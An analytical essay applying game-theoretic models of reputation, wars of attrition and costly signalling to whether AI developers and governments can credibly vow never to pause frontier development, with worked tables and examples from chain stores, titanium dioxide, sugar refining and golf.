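The model assumes that a rival would rather stay out than face a fight, as in a game of chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival races regardless, its *b* is above 1. Kreps and Wilson call such a challenger strong. It enters at every opportunity, even when it is certain to face a fight, so no reputation for fanaticism will deter a government with these preferences.

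Where *b* is below 1, the number of rounds matters most. An incumbent with shops in 100 towns has many chances to use its reputation, but AI developers may have only a few more generations of models before one gains a decisive lead. The table shows how likely rivals must think it is that they face a committed type before they stay out.

| Challenges left | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.75 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
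| 3 | 12.5% | 42% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 12% |

If *b* is 0.9, a rival would gain nine times as much from an unopposed challenge as it would lose in a fight. With five generations to go, it would be deterred only if it thought the leader was more likely than not to be a fanatic.

However, Selten's argument needs a known last round, and nobody knows which generation will be the last. The paper *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation can survive in that game if there is even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Milgrom and Roberts show that deterrence can also survive without any committed types, because fighting every challenger can be an equilibrium if the rounds go on forever and the incumbent is patient enough. But always giving way can be an equilibrium too, as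 can countless patterns in between. An uncertain end therefore makes it possible for rivals to believe a vow never to pause, but doesn't make it likely that they will.

Reputation is also very fragile in the model, since giving way once destroys it permanently. Kreps and Wilson accept this criticism as fair and add that "the power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility". An AI developer with a reputation for never pausing could lose it by publicly delaying once for a week, so it would have a reason to continue despite warnings it would otherwise heed.

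A fight would lose a chain store some profit, but in AI it could cause a disaster. A formula from Milgrom and Roberts gives the largest loss worth risking. Let *r* be the weight the incumbent gives to the next round compared with the present one, and let *q* be the share of challengers who would enter even if they were certain to face a fight. When many rounds remain, fighting is worthwhile only if the loss from it is less than *r*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*(1 − *q*)) times the extra value of a round without a challenger. If *r* is 0.8 and every challenger would avoid a certain fight, the incumbent can accept a loss of up to 4 times that value. If half of them would enter anyway, the limit drops to two thirds of it. A leader with one or two rivals that will never give up should therefore take much smaller risks for its reputation.

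Impatience can eliminate the incentive. In Kreps and Wilson's version, an incumbent gives way at the first challenge if it weights the next round at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the present one, which is a third if *a* is 2. A company running out of money or a president near the end of a term might be that impatient.

An AI race can also end suddenly if one side wins outright or causes a catastrophe. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies games in which the players' actions can end play permanently. In a chain-store game where giving way may finish the incumbent, a reputation can become useless even to a very patient incumbent, which may do no better than the worst payoff its opponents can force on it. Deterrence returns if the incumbent expects the game to last long enough to make fighting worthwhile and challengers with the same beliefs about it always act alike. Neither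 condition looks safe to assume in AI, where a change of leader or a border crisis could change a rival's behaviour without changing its beliefs.

### Rivals who stay in the game

Kreps and Wilson solved one game, while Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. If the opponents see some chance, however small, that the player will always take the action it would most like to commit to, then a patient enough player earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as if it had actually committed.

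Wolitzky (2024) explains the proof in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each time the player takes an action that opponents thought unlikely, their estimate of the probability that the player is committed rises by at least a fixed factor. This can happen only a limited number of times because a probability cannot exceed 1. If opponents respond as the player wants whenever they expect the action with a probability of at least *q*, they fail to do so in at most log(prior)/log(*q*) rounds, where the prior is their initial estimate that the player is committed.

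With a prior of 1 per cent and a *q* of 0.5, that comes to at most six rounds. The worst case for the incumbent in the earlier example is therefore six fights at the start, followed by peace. If *a* is 2 and each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the incumbent is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1.82 out of a possible 2. If each round counts for 20 per cent less, the guaranteed minimum is −0.21, which is worse than giving way every time. In AI, a round may last a year or more and much can change between rounds, so a discount of 20 per cent is not extreme.

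Start-ups most resemble the opponents in this theorem, because each decides more or less once whether to raise the money for a frontier model and can see how the leaders treated earlier entrants. The governments of the United States and China, by contrast, will face each other in every round.

A long-lived rival is harder to convince because it cares about what happens after it gives way. It may suspect, for instance, that the leader will race only until the rival drops out and will then do something worse. The leader cannot disprove this by racing, however long it races, because the suspicion is about what it will do after the rival drops out. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, found the condition under which this problem disappears. The action the leader would most like to commit to must hold the rival to its minimax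 payoff, the lowest payoff that anyone can force on a rival who responds as well as it can. The rival then has no reason to fear that giving way will lead to something worse.

Chicken, as the payoff table describes it, meets Schmidt's condition. If the actor races, the rival can still get 2 by pausing, and the actor cannot push a sensible rival below that. But an AI race would continue after the rival pauses, which the table leaves out. A country in the lead with vastly superior AI might later be able to disarm the rival or dictate terms to it. If Chinese leaders fear this, losing the race is not the worst outcome the United States can impose, and Schmidt's guarantee no longer applies. This gives a country in the lead another reason to offer assurance along with a vow to race.

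Schmidt also requires the player with the reputation to be much more patient than the rival. Wolitzky explains that equal patience causes trouble because a rival that cares more about the future must be more convinced before it gives way, and the player must keep making sacrifices longer to maintain its reputation. It is hard to argue that Washington, which can change its policy at every election, has far more patience than Beijing.

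Rivals also observe AI development only imperfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study opponents who see a noisy signal of each action instead of the action itself. They prove that a strategic player cannot keep a reputation for some behaviour permanently unless that behaviour would be part of an equilibrium even if everyone knew the player's type. Once a reputation is strong, one bad signal hardly changes opponents' beliefs, so a small lapse does the player little harm. Cripps and colleagues explain that the player therefore keeps lapsing, and the accumulated signals eventually reveal its type.

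A laboratory famous for never pausing could stop a training run for a month and blame the delay on a shortage of chips. In plain chicken it would have no reason to, because racing is its best move once the rival has paused, so its reputation can last. But if the rival has dropped out and the next model shows signs of danger, a strategic leader would want to slow down, and every quiet delay would weaken the belief that it never stops. The race may end before that belief wears away. A change of leadership can also renew a reputation, since rivals who had come to see one president as a bluffer would have to judge the next one afresh. Wolitzky reports that even a small, constant chance of a change of type is enough to preserve the effect.

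### The value of seeming to reciprocate

In these models, a small prior probability can greatly change the outcome, so the choice of prior matters. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any result by choosing the right small doubt. Fudenberg and Maskin proved something close to this in 1986, as Wolitzky explains. If each player has a small chance of being committed to a suitable strategy, a long enough game can produce almost any payoffs that leave both sides better off than a basic equilibrium. So an actor that wants to exploit its rivals' doubts should ask which doubt would help it most, and fanaticism is only one option.

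Selten's reasoning implies that both sides will defect in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that one player sees a small chance that the other will follow tit-for-tat, a rule of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. An AI developer following this rule would pause at first, then pause or race depending on what its rival had just done.

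A strategic player gains by imitating the reciprocator, because if it defects while its rival is cooperating, the rival learns that it is strategic and both then defect until the end. The rival cooperates too, since a defection would provoke one in return. In a long enough game, both sides therefore cooperate until near the end, and the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a fixed limit however long the game is.

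In a three-round version, a joint pause is worth 1 to each side, a joint race 0, racing alone 1.5, and pausing alone −1. A strategic player always races in the last round. In the second round, the rival gains 1 overall by pausing if the actor is a true reciprocator, because the actor will then pause in the last round and let the rival race alone. If the actor is only pretending, it races in the second round, and a rival that pauses loses 1. The rival therefore pauses in the second round if it thinks the actor is more likely than not a true reciprocator. With that belief, both sides also pause in the first round, even if the actor is pretending.

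The published guarantee is weak for longer games and smaller priors. With the same payoffs and a prior of 1 per cent, the formula rules out defection only while more than 703 rounds remain. The economists warn that their limits are loose. When the rival is certain that it faces a reciprocator, the formula still allows defection in the last ten rounds, although one would expect it only in the final one. It is therefore uncertain how much a 1 per cent chance of reciprocity would achieve over the few rounds that an AI competition may last.

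There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. Andreoni and Miller tested it in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged that it predicted behaviour well. Their subjects were individuals playing for modest stakes, so the result is better evidence about the model's logic than about governments.

Cooperation can continue even when neither side fools the other. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the rival knows that the other player is strategic, but the other player is not sure that the rival knows. The strategic player keeps imitating a reciprocator, and the rival pretends to believe it, because both do better that way. Two governments could sustain a joint slowdown in a similar way, even if each were privately sure that the other was acting out of self-interest.

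Merely seeming peaceful is less useful. In another version of the model, a player might prefer joint cooperation to defecting against a cooperator. If only one player is unsure whether the other has this preference, both defect throughout. If both are unsure, cooperation becomes possible but not assured. So a government that says it would prefer everyone to pause also needs to convince its rivals that it will resume racing if they do.

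The next table compares three reputations in the games introduced earlier. Each figure is the actor's payoff, on the same scale of 1 to 4, if the rival believes the reputation and makes its best reply. In the last column, the rival expects the actor to match its choice, so it chooses between a joint pause and a joint race.

| Game | Never pause | Always pause | Pause if the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
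| Chicken | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A reputation for never pausing is best only in chicken, and even there a rival with its own reputation to protect may hold out much longer. The conditional reputation does at least as well as the other two in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. It is never the worst choice, which is attractive to an actor that does not know which game its rival thinks they are playing. It also lets the actor stop when its own models look dangerous, as long as the rival will stop too.

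However, a reputation for pausing when rivals pause works only if each side can see what the other is doing. A reciprocator has to tell a real pause from a secret training run. If it misses a secret run, its rival gets ahead, and if it suspects one that isn't happening, it may restart the race by retaliating against a rival that had kept its word. An actor known for never pausing does not need to inspect anyone's data centres, and its product launches show that it is still racing. An actor with no way to check on its rivals may therefore prefer to look unstoppable, provided those rivals can tolerate second place.

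The better choice also depends on the audience. A leading American laboratory might want start-ups to think it will never stop, since many of them would then drop out, but it might want Chinese developers to expect it to pause if they do. Both groups watch the same behaviour, so a pause agreed with China would show the start-ups that the laboratory can stop. A reputation for pausing only when every serious competitor pauses might suit both audiences, because no start-up could bring about a pause on its own.

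## When both sides vow never to stop

Kreps and Wilson's incumbent faced challengers with no reputation for fanaticism of their own. But if one side in an AI race can gain by looking unstoppable, its rival can try the same, and each may then hold out, hoping the other gives way. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

### Outlasting the rival

Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) models two sides that must divide a prize worth 1. In AI, the prize might be the commercial and political benefits of the technology, and conceding would mean pausing on the other side's terms. Each side *i* demands a share *a*ᵢ, and the two demands add up to more than 1. If one side concedes, the other gets its full demand and the conceding side gets the rest. The prize loses value to side *i* over time at a rate *r*ᵢ, which measures that side's impatience. Side *i* also has a prior probability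 *z*ᵢ of being a committed type, which never accepts less than its demand.

Suppose both sides demand 0.7 and discount the future at 0.1 a year, so a year's delay costs them about a tenth of whatever they eventually get. A side that concedes today gets 0.3. If it waits, the delay costs it 0.03 a year, but it gains an extra 0.4 if the rival concedes in the meantime. Waiting and conceding are equally good if the rival's rate of concession times 0.4 equals 0.03, which makes the rate 0.075 a year. In general, side *i* concedes at the rate

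*r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ)/(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1),

which keeps side *j* indifferent between waiting and conceding. If *i* conceded more slowly, *j* would give up at once. If *i* conceded faster, *j* would simply wait, and *i* would have no reason to put off a concession that it was going to make anyway.

Only strategic types concede, so each side looks more likely to be a fanatic the longer it holds out. At a concession rate of 0.075 a year, a side that starts with a 10 per cent chance of being a fanatic would look certain to be one after 30.7 years. A side that starts at 1 per cent would need 61.4 years. Abreu and Gul prove that both sides must reach that point at the same moment. If one side reached it first, a strategic rival would concede immediately, so the first side would not have conceded just before then.

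The weaker side's reputation therefore has to rise to match the stronger side's at the start. In this example, the weaker side concedes at once with a probability of 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance that it is a fanatic rises from 1 to 10 per cent, and the two sides continue as equals. The stronger side's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the weaker side's is 0.30.

If both sides start at 10 per cent, neither concedes at once and each expects only 0.30. The remaining 0.40 is lost, almost all to delay. Half of these standoffs last more than four and a half years, and there is a 1 per cent chance that both sides are fanatics and never settle. The next table shows what happens as the two sides take turns improving their reputations.

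| Chance that A is a fanatic | Chance that B is a fanatic | Strategic A expects | Strategic B expects | Chance that they never settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2% |

A gains by looking ten times as fanatical as B, but loses the whole gain when B catches up. Both are then back where they started, except that permanent deadlock is a hundred times as likely. Splitting the prize equally at the start would have given each side 0.5.

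### Impatience, greed and other rivals

A patient side has an advantage even if both sides have the same reputation. Suppose both start with a reputation of 10 per cent and demand 0.7, but the patient side discounts the future at 0.05 a year and the impatient side at 0.1. The impatient side then concedes at once with a probability of 0.68, and the patient side expects a payoff of 0.57. A company that depends on its next round of funding would be in a weak position against a government that can wait.

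Demanding a larger share weakens a side's position. If one side demands 0.8 of the total and the other 0.7, and they are otherwise equal, the greedier side concedes at once with a probability of 0.54. Its expected share is 0.30, compared with 0.47 for the more modest side. The modest side would get only 0.2 by conceding, so it loses little by waiting. A government that seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance faces the same problem, because a rival that would gain almost nothing by conceding has little to lose by holding out.

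Abreu and Gul also consider the case where each side can choose among many stubborn demands to imitate. As the chance that either side is truly fanatical approaches zero, delay disappears and the more patient side gets the larger share. Two equally patient sides each demand about half. The wasteful standoff therefore depends on a lack of moderate demands that a rival would believe are final. "We will take 55 per cent and no less" may be a better bluff than "we will never pause", provided a rival could believe that a leader would refuse anything below 55 per cent.

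The model has some experimental support. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, introduced stubborn types into laboratory bargaining and found that subjects imitated them. But according to *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026), the subjects also made more aggressive demands and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts. Delay may therefore be worse in practice than the model suggests.

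In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, a central player bargains with two opponents at once. The central player is either a fanatic in both disputes or in neither, so conceding to one opponent shows the other that it is not a fanatic. This link between the disputes changes the outcome only if one of the opponents starts with the strongest reputation of the three. The central player then never does better than it would in two separate disputes, and can do worse. The weaker opponent may benefit, especially if the central player has more at stake in its dispute with the stronger one. The United States might be in this position if it refused to slow AI development for China while it argued with Europe over regulation. If Beijing had the strongest reputation for stubbornness, Europe could get better terms than it would if the two disputes were separate.

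### When waiting can end in disaster

Abreu and Gul's bargainers lose only time while they wait, but two AI developers that race while each waits for the other to pause may also cause an accident. Suppose that the yearly risk of an accident is *h* for as long as both race, that an accident destroys the prize, and that it also costs each side an extra amount *D*. Suppose too that the danger ends when one side concedes. The rate at which side *i* must concede to keep side *j* indifferent then becomes

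[(*r*ⱼ + *h*)(1 − *a*ᵢ) + *hD*]/(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1).

The next table applies this formula to the example in which both sides demand 0.7 and start at 10 per cent.

| Yearly accident risk | Extra cost of an accident to each side | Concession rate per year | Chance that the standoff ends in an accident | Each strategic side expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.075 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | None | 0.113 | 18% | 0.30 |
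| 0.05 | The value of the prize | 0.238 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | Ten times the prize | 1.363 | 2.7% | 0.30 |

Fear of an accident makes both sides concede sooner, and the worse an accident would be, the less likely one becomes. But neither side gains from the shorter standoff, because each can still expect only what it would get by conceding on the first day. A stronger reputation also gives the same advantage as before, so a side with a 10 per cent chance of being a fanatic still expects 0.66 against one with a 1 per cent chance. The biggest change is that two real fanatics will now race until an accident stops them. If each side has a 10 per cent chance of being a fanatic, the probability of an accident therefore cannot fall below 1 per cent, however terrible the accident would be. The table leaves out the losses an accident would cause people outside the contest.

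These results depend heavily on the assumption that conceding ends the danger. If the winner carries on alone at the same speed, as it vowed to, the side that concedes gives up its share of the prize and is no safer, so fear of an accident gives it no reason to concede. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race of this kind, in which a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions under which both countries race at an expected loss.

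*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, combines the risk of accidents with the possibility that a firm is a fanatic that never stops. An ordinary firm wants to stop if its rival does too, but it takes time to notice that the rival has stopped. A firm that stops while a fanatic races loses profits to it and is still exposed to the danger it creates, so it does better to race. A reputation for never pausing therefore makes the rival keep racing, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it makes the rival give way.

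In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, disaster is certain only if the firms distrust each other a great deal. If a unit of time is a year, racing causes an average of one accident per year, and a firm takes an average of two years to notice that its rival has stopped. Their formulas imply that both firms will race until disaster in every equilibrium if each thinks the other is at least 92 per cent likely to be a fanatic. If each thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the probability that two strategic firms race forever is at most 4.4 per cent. But when accidents are less frequent, less distrust is enough to make disaster certain. If the accident rate is 0.55 instead of 1, disaster is certain once each firm puts the chance that the other is a fanatic above 56 per cent.

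Better monitoring doesn't always help these firms. If a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to keep racing until it has proof that the rival has. So when trust is moderate, slightly faster detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. But much faster detection makes it worthwhile to stop first, because the rival will soon follow.

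### Sane countries that imitate crazy ones

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) studies similar doubts between countries that can go to war. In its simplest example, country A chooses whether to attack country B. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A can accept an armistice or launch a total war. When everyone knows that both leaders are sane, A keeps the peace, because B would retaliate and A would have to accept an armistice. A crazy A always attacks and, if B retaliates, always launches a total war, which is worse for B than surrender.

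Now suppose that B thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that A is crazy, and values an armistice at 1.1 and surrender at 1. A sane A then bluffs by attacking about 10 per cent of the time, much as Kreps and Wilson's incumbent bluffs only some of the time near the end of its game. B retaliates against about 91 per cent of attacks. The chance of war is about 10 per cent, and more than nine in ten of these wars are between two sane countries. Bluffing gains A nothing on average, because B retaliates just often enough to cancel the benefit.

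In the full model, either country may be crazy. After an attack, B makes A an offer, and the two go to war if A rejects it. A crazy B makes a stingy offer and wages total war if A rejects it. A sane B can bluff by making the same offer. The table below shows results calculated from the model's formulas, using one of Acharya and Grillo's sets of payoffs.

| Chance that A is crazy | Chance that B is crazy | What a sane A does | What a sane B does if attacked | Does a sane A gain? |
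|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Over 4.8% | Keeps the peace | Concedes | No |
| Over 23% | Under 4.8% | Always attacks | Concedes | Yes |
| Under 23% | 0.8% to 4.8% | Sometimes attacks | Concedes or bluffs, and A accepts either offer | No |
| 2.8% to 23% | Under 0.8% | Always attacks | Concedes or bluffs, and A sometimes fights over a bluff | Yes |
| Under 2.8% | Under 0.8% | Sometimes attacks | Concedes, compromises or bluffs, and A sometimes fights over a bluff | No |

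Imitating a crazy country helps A only if A already has a fairly strong reputation for madness and B looks sane. It works best when A looks so dangerous that B never dares to bluff. Two sane countries can end up at war only in the last two rows, where each is fairly sure the other is sane and so is willing to test it. In the last row, A risks war but gains nothing on average. A would do better if it could convince B that it would bluff less often, but B would have no reason to believe such a promise.

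Acharya and Grillo report that about three quarters of wars in this example are between sane countries if each is 99 per cent sure that the other is sane. (By their own formulas, A has to be slightly surer, at about 99.2 per cent.)

A vow never to pause differs from the madness in Acharya and Grillo's model, where a crazy A will settle for an offer that B prefers to war. They note that if A's demand were so large that B preferred to fight, B would never meet it, and a sane A would gain nothing by imitating a crazy one. A country that would reject any terms for a pause comes close to making such a demand. In the model, the crazy A also stays satisfied once B has met its demand. Acharya and Grillo leave the possibility of further demands to future work.

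### Whether an organisation can be a fanatic

All these models assume that each side has a fixed type. That is a strong assumption for a company or a state, because its members disagree and its leaders and policies change. AI companies' statements also make fanaticism hard to believe. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that by September, Hassabis, Altman and Musk had all voiced support for Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development.

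Abreu and Gul have a partial answer. Their committed type can stand for a rule of thumb or a bargaining convention, not only a madman. They call their model "very minimalist" and suggest extending it to richer kinds of stubbornness and to particular institutions, such as firms that bargain with unions. They also discuss a version by the economist Shinsuke Kambe in which both sides start as ordinary bargainers, but each may become attached to its demand after making it. The results are similar, and this version fits a politician who makes a vow for effect and then finds it too embarrassing to drop. Acharya and Grillo add that their crazy type only has to choose the aggressive action often enough, not every time.

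These replies reduce the problems of occasional lapses and acquired stubbornness, but they don't deal with changes of leadership. Suppose B is certain that A's present leader is a fanatic but thinks a successor might concede. With demands of 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.1, B should wait if the chance that such a successor takes over is more than 7.5 per cent a year. If B knew the date of the handover and was sure the new leader would concede, it would be willing to wait almost eight and a half years. American presidents normally serve no more than eight, so even a president whom Beijing believed to be a complete fanatic might not persuade it to give way. Beijing would still have to be confident that the race would remain open until the successor arrived, and it has little reason for that confidence when the technology is moving fast.

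## Making the vow believable through spending and binding contracts

Anyone can vow never to pause, so a rival will look for actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending money upfront that can't be recovered whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops. Or a leader can tie hands by setting up a penalty that applies only if they back down, such as the anger of voters who heard a public threat.

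### What each kind of cost does

Suppose an AI company learns that its next model is dangerous. Continuing would now cost it an expected $20 billion, while pausing would cost nothing. The table shows its payoffs, in billions of dollars, with and without an earlier signal.

| Earlier signal | Payoff if it pauses | Payoff if it continues | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −20 | Pause |
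| It has already spent 50 | −50 | −70 | Pause |
| It must pay 50 if it pauses | −50 | −20 | Continue |

The sunk 50 lowers both payoffs equally, so the company still pauses. Rivals can still learn something from the spending. If driving a rival out is worth 80 to one company and 30 to another, only the first would spend 50 to do it. But the rival learns only how much the company wanted to win at the time, and a frightening test result could later change how much it wants to.

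In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so makes war more likely. In AI, the added danger is that the company continues with a model it would otherwise have stopped, as the table's last row shows. Fearon called it a puzzle that the logic against bluffing fails in some real cases. In Kreps and Wilson's model of reputation, a strategic player often bluffs, so an expensive signal does not prove that the sender will follow through.

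Many real actions both cost money and make it easier to follow through. Mobilising troops, for example, makes it easier to fight. Similarly, a company that has built a data centre needs less new money to train its next model, so it will carry on in some cases where a company without one would stop.

### Building capacity to keep others out

Economists studied this second effect in the context of factories. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can deter newcomers by building enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it stands idle. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible. Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, added that the newcomer will ask how much of that capacity the established firm would use after entry.

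In a simple version of Dixit's model, the price is 120 minus the number of units on sale. Each unit costs 20 to make, plus 40 for the capacity to make it, and a newcomer must also pay 100 to enter. If neither firm has built capacity yet, each makes 20 units, and the newcomer earns a profit of 300 after paying to enter.

Now suppose the established firm has already built capacity for 40 units. Making each unit costs it only another 20, so it makes all 40 even if the newcomer enters. The newcomer's best reply is to make 10 units, which earns it exactly the 100 that entry costs, so it has no reason to enter. The established firm then earns 800, compared with at most 450 if it lets the newcomer in. But if entry cost only 25, the established firm would have to make 50 units to keep the newcomer out. Even with capacity for 50, it would make only about 47 once the newcomer had entered, so the extra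 capacity would not keep the newcomer out.

This assumes that the established firm cannot get its money back. If it can rent out unused capacity, it loses some rent on each unit it makes, so it leaves more of the market to the newcomer.

| Share of the capacity's cost that rent would recover | Units the established firm makes after entry | Newcomer's gain from entering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
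| Half | 33 | 78 |
| All | 20 | 300 |

AI data centres are easier to rent out than most factories. A company that stops training a frontier model can lease its computers to others or use them to run the models it already sells. A huge data centre may therefore deter newcomers from selling AI services, but it is poor evidence that its owner would never pause development.

### What firms did when rivals expanded

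In the early 1970s, DuPont began building a plant twice the normal size to pre-empt its rivals in titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. This is the best-known case of expansion as deterrence, and the economist Pankaj Ghemawat studied it. *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, a set of lecture slides on the case, puts DuPont's market share at 34 per cent and its nearest rival National Lead's at 23 per cent, in an industry with a capacity of 770,000 tons.

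The slides also suggest that rivals might have stayed small whatever DuPont built, because their costs were higher. Only DuPont could run the efficient chloride process on cheap, low-grade ore, and two thirds of its capacity worked this way. The Federal Trade Commission, which had accused DuPont of trying to monopolise the market, dismissed the case in 1980 largely because it accepted that DuPont's lower costs justified the expansion. Studies of other industries disagree about whether firms commonly hold spare capacity to keep rivals out.

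The dominant American sugar refiner fought newcomers with price wars. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) compares prices with costs between 1887 and 1914 and concludes that the wars after two major waves of entry were predatory. Most clearly, they let the refiner buy newcomers and small competitors for less. They may also have deterred later refinery construction, but the evidence is weaker. The refiner fought only when price wars cost it little, and an AI company facing a dangerous model could not count on such low costs.

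Announcements alone sometimes make rivals retreat. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, examined why firms in eleven North American pulp and paper industries abandoned expansions they had already announced. Each unexpected project that rivals then announced multiplied a firm's odds of abandoning its own by about 1.25, according to estimates in the paper's supplement. One such surprise would raise a 10 per cent chance of abandonment to about 12 per cent. When Christensen and Caves counted only r
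ival projects in the same region, the multiplier was about 1.6.

However, rivals' surprise announcements led firms to abandon projects only in the less concentrated industries. In more concentrated industries, they made firms more likely to finish their projects. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies and so resembles the concentrated industries, which makes an announcement less likely to deter rivals. Christensen and Caves also tested whether firms with a record of finishing projects were more likely to finish the next one, but none of their six measures of reputation had a statistically significant effect. Projects announced without a date had about 30 times the odds of abandonment.

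### Whether trailing contestants give up

Professional golf offers a way to measure discouragement, because the same players compete with and without an outstanding favourite. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) found that when Tiger Woods took part, other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing. Brown estimated that it was worth about $6 million to Woods between 1999 and 2006 (*Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition*, 2011).

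Later work casts doubt on the finding. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, describe a critique by Connolly and Rendleman, who found that the result did not hold when they added missing tournaments or accounted for conditions that affect every player in a tournament. Another team used the tour's nearly random pairings and found that playing alongside Woods did not worsen a golfer's score. Babington and colleagues repeated Brown's analysis and extended it to women's golf and to men's and women's alpine skiing, comparing athletes with their own average performance on the same course. They found little robust evidence that superstars discouraged other competitors. Low-ranked women skiers may have done slightly better against the champion Lindsey Vonn.

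The raw figures could easily mislead. Before any adjustment, top-ranked men scored six strokes worse in tournaments that Woods entered. Most of that gap probably had nothing to do with discouragement, since Woods may have chosen harder courses.

Laboratory experiments give more support to the idea that weak contestants give up. Babington and colleagues cite an experiment by Herbertz and Sliwka in which participants tried less hard when someone else was the favourite. In *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (2010), Wieland Müller and Andrew Schotter found that less able subjects tended to make little or no effort, while abler ones worked harder than theory predicted. These subjects lost at most a small prize by quitting, whereas a company that leaves frontier AI might lose its staff and investors.

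A good second prize keeps people trying even when they are unlikely to win the first. Szymanski and Valletti, economists whose model Babington and colleagues use, remark that they would not bother to run hard against Usain Bolt for a single prize, but would if there were a second. In their model, weak players facing an overwhelming favourite compete for second place as if the favourite were absent. Trailing AI companies may likewise keep competing with one another, because the runner-up still has a model to sell.

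### AI pledges and who could undo them

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a venture intending to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Musk replied that the backers did not have the money. In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that being too slow was the bigger risk. His remark expresses resolve but does not commit Meta to anything. At a White House dinner that month, he also pledged that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in America by 2028, and a microphone then recorded him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted.

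Some of the biggest figures were not firm. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* mentions a "slew of announcements" in 2025 about building with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung, Oracle and others. Nvidia's part was a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and in early 2026 it settled on $30 billion. Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025, but three months later the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030.

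Actual spending was still enormous. In 2025, Amazon spent roughly $130 billion on capital projects, Alphabet $91 billion and Meta $72 billion. Early in 2026, they forecast spending about $200 billion, $175 to 185 billion and $115 to 135 billion respectively that year, mostly on AI. Borrowing also grew, with Meta selling $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and arranging about $27 billion of outside financing for a data centre in Louisiana.

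The next table asks how firmly each kind of commitment would hold a company or government to its vow.

| Device | Who could undo it | Price of undoing it | Does it penalise a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | The buyer, by cancelling with the supplier's consent or reselling | Fees or a loss on resale | Slightly, since the chips can run existing models |
| Power contracts | The buyer, by paying the utility | Minimum payments and exit fees | Slightly, for the same reason |
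| Debt | The borrower, by repaying, or the lenders, by easing the terms | The sum owed, or a loss to the lenders | Yes, if revenue depends on the next model |
| Public vows | The speaker or a successor | Embarrassment, and perhaps a lower share price | Somewhat |
| Laws blocking regulation | The legislature or the courts | Political effort | No, since companies can still pause by choice |

Under rules that Ohio approved in 2025, large new data centres supplied by the utility AEP must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. But this minimum charge is the same whether a company trains new models or only runs old ones, so in Fearon's terms the contract is closer to a sunk cost than to tied hands.

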